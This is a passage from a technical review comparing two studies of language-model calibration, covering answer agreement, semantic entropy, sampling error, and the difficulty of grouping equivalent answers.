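Müller and colleagues found that only answer agreement was well calibrated. Claim-conditioned probability failed largely because it is a product over tokens, which shrinks as the response gets longer. If each token contributes a factor of 0.99, a response of 2,403 tokens scores about $3 \times 10^{-11}$. This failure is little evidence about scores that average over tokens. The researchers left out perplexity because it can exceed 1, but its inverse, the geometric mean of the token probabilities, always lies between 0 and 1. The experiment therefore doesn't show that every token-based score fails on long answers.

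They also defined agreement differently from a vote on the final answer. For multiple-choice questions, they asked about each of the four options separately, and each response ended with a yes or no verdict on that option. They compared final answers directly only on the three arithmetic datasets.

### How far the two studies conflict

Nakkiran and colleagues report that tuning and step-by-step reasoning can break calibration over meanings, while Müller and colleagues report that this calibration persists in tuned models that reason at length. Müller and colleagues present their result as an extension of the earlier work, which they describe as limited to short, single-step answers. But Nakkiran and colleagues also tested long reasoning in mathematics, and base models lost calibration there.

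| | Nakkiran and colleagues | Müller and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Base and instruction-tuned | Instruction-tuned and reasoning |
| Questions | Open questions on facts and mathematics | Multiple-choice science, and arithmetic |
| Samples | 50 per question | 10 per arithmetic question or answer option |
| What gets a confidence | The most common answer | Every sampled response |
| Main evidence | A smoothed version of ECE | Calibration plots, and the correlation between confidence and accuracy |

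The same outputs can look good or bad depending on whether only the most common answer gets a confidence or every response does. Suppose that for every problem in a set, six of ten responses give the right answer and the other four give four different wrong ones. The most common answer has a confidence of 0.6 and is always right, so Nakkiran and colleagues would record a gap of 0.4 between confidence and accuracy. Müller and colleagues would score the six right responses at 0.6 and the four wrong ones at 0.1. Accuracy then rises from 0 to 1 as confidence rises, a perfect correlation, and the ECE is 0.28. Nakkiran and colleagues found weak majorities of this kind on GSM8K, a dataset both groups used.

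The yes-or-no verdicts make a high correlation even easier to reach. Only one of the two verdicts on an option can be right, so if the larger side of a 7–3 vote is right 70% of the time, the smaller side is right 30% of the time, and the lower half of the calibration curve mirrors the upper half. Suppose the majority is right 60% of the time whether the vote is 6–4 or unanimous. A user then learns nothing from the size of the majority, yet the correlation between confidence and accuracy across the ten possible scores is 0.90. The verdicts are also easier than the original questions. "No" is right for three options out of four, so a model that always said no would agree with itself completely and be right 75% of the time.

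Calibration plots would expose such cases, and Müller and colleagues judge from theirs that confidence matches accuracy well across models and question sets. Their result is good evidence that answer agreement stays informative after tuning and long reasoning, when the other three methods do not. It is weaker evidence that an agreement of 0.7 means a 70% chance of being right. Nakkiran and colleagues found that the two can differ, but this doesn't contradict Müller and colleagues' result, and the theory Nakkiran and colleagues propose predicts where calibration should appear without ruling it out elsewhere. Disagreement remains over how well calibrated tuned models are on problems like GSM8K. Applying both definitions of confidence to the same responses would show how much of the disagreement comes from how confidence is measured.

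### Cost and sampling error

Reasoning models wrote an average of 4,194 tokens per response on GPQA. At that length, generating ten responses for each of four options would take about 168,000 tokens per question, whereas teacher forcing scores an existing response in one pass.

A share computed from ten samples is also imprecise. If a model would name Paris 70% of the time, the share in ten samples has a standard error of 0.14, so it could easily come out as 0.5 or 0.9. With 50 samples, the standard error is 0.06. This noise matters most to someone deciding whether to trust a single answer, because it largely averages out when researchers measure calibration over thousands of questions.

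### Mistakes that every sample repeats

Agreement between samples can't reveal a mistake the model makes every time. If it always translates "Je serai titulaire" as "I will begin", ten samples agree perfectly and the semantic entropy is zero. Training several models on the same data helps only if they make different mistakes, as the copied French sentences showed. Müller and colleagues list repeated errors as a risk, but say these weren't systematic on their question sets.

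Disagreement can also mislead. If the question had been "Name a city in France", the same ten answers would all be correct, but their semantic entropy would still be 0.80. This may partly explain why the agreement methods in *Why Don't You Know?* did worse than the plain sequence probability once the questions included ones with several correct answers or missing details.

### Deciding which answers are the same

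The score also depends on the grouping. If the software fails to group "The host was Paris" with the other Paris answers, the groups contain 5, 2, 2 and 1 answers. The confidence in Paris then falls from 0.7 to 0.5, and the semantic entropy rises from 0.80 to 1.22. If the software instead wrongly merges Lyon and Nice, the entropy falls from 0.80 to 0.61.

Nakkiran and colleagues could mostly compare final results as text for mathematics questions, whether the model answered in a phrase or with worked reasoning. For factual questions, they used a 14-billion-parameter language model to extract a short answer and decide whether answers matched, as "Seattle" and "Seattle, WA" do. Müller and colleagues checked the extraction step by giving 10,000 multiple-choice responses to three models, which agreed on whether the verdict was correct in 97.7% of cases. Open questions would probably produce more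 errors, because a yes or no verdict is about the easiest thing to extract.

Long texts are hard to group because they often have no single answer to compare. Two summaries may agree on nine facts and differ on the tenth, and it is unclear whether they belong in the same group. If samples agree on each of ten facts 90% of the time, independently, they agree on all ten only 35% of the time. Splitting each text into claims avoids this problem but takes much more work. When Müller and colleagues tried it on scientific answers, they often got tens or hundreds of trivial or irrelevant claims, each of which needed its own check. They left semantic entropy out of their comparison for this reason, and because earlier tests of it covered only short factual answers and didn't measure calibration.

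Translations pose the opposite problem, since all the good ones belong in the same group. A grouping method has to treat "start" and "begin" as equivalent in some sentences but not in others. Deciding which requires reading the source and is nearly as hard as judging the translation itself. BLEUVar measures overlap instead of grouping translations, so it counts harmless synonyms as disagreement. Reverse mutual information needs no grouping because every model scores the same text, but it requires several trained models and access to their probabilities.
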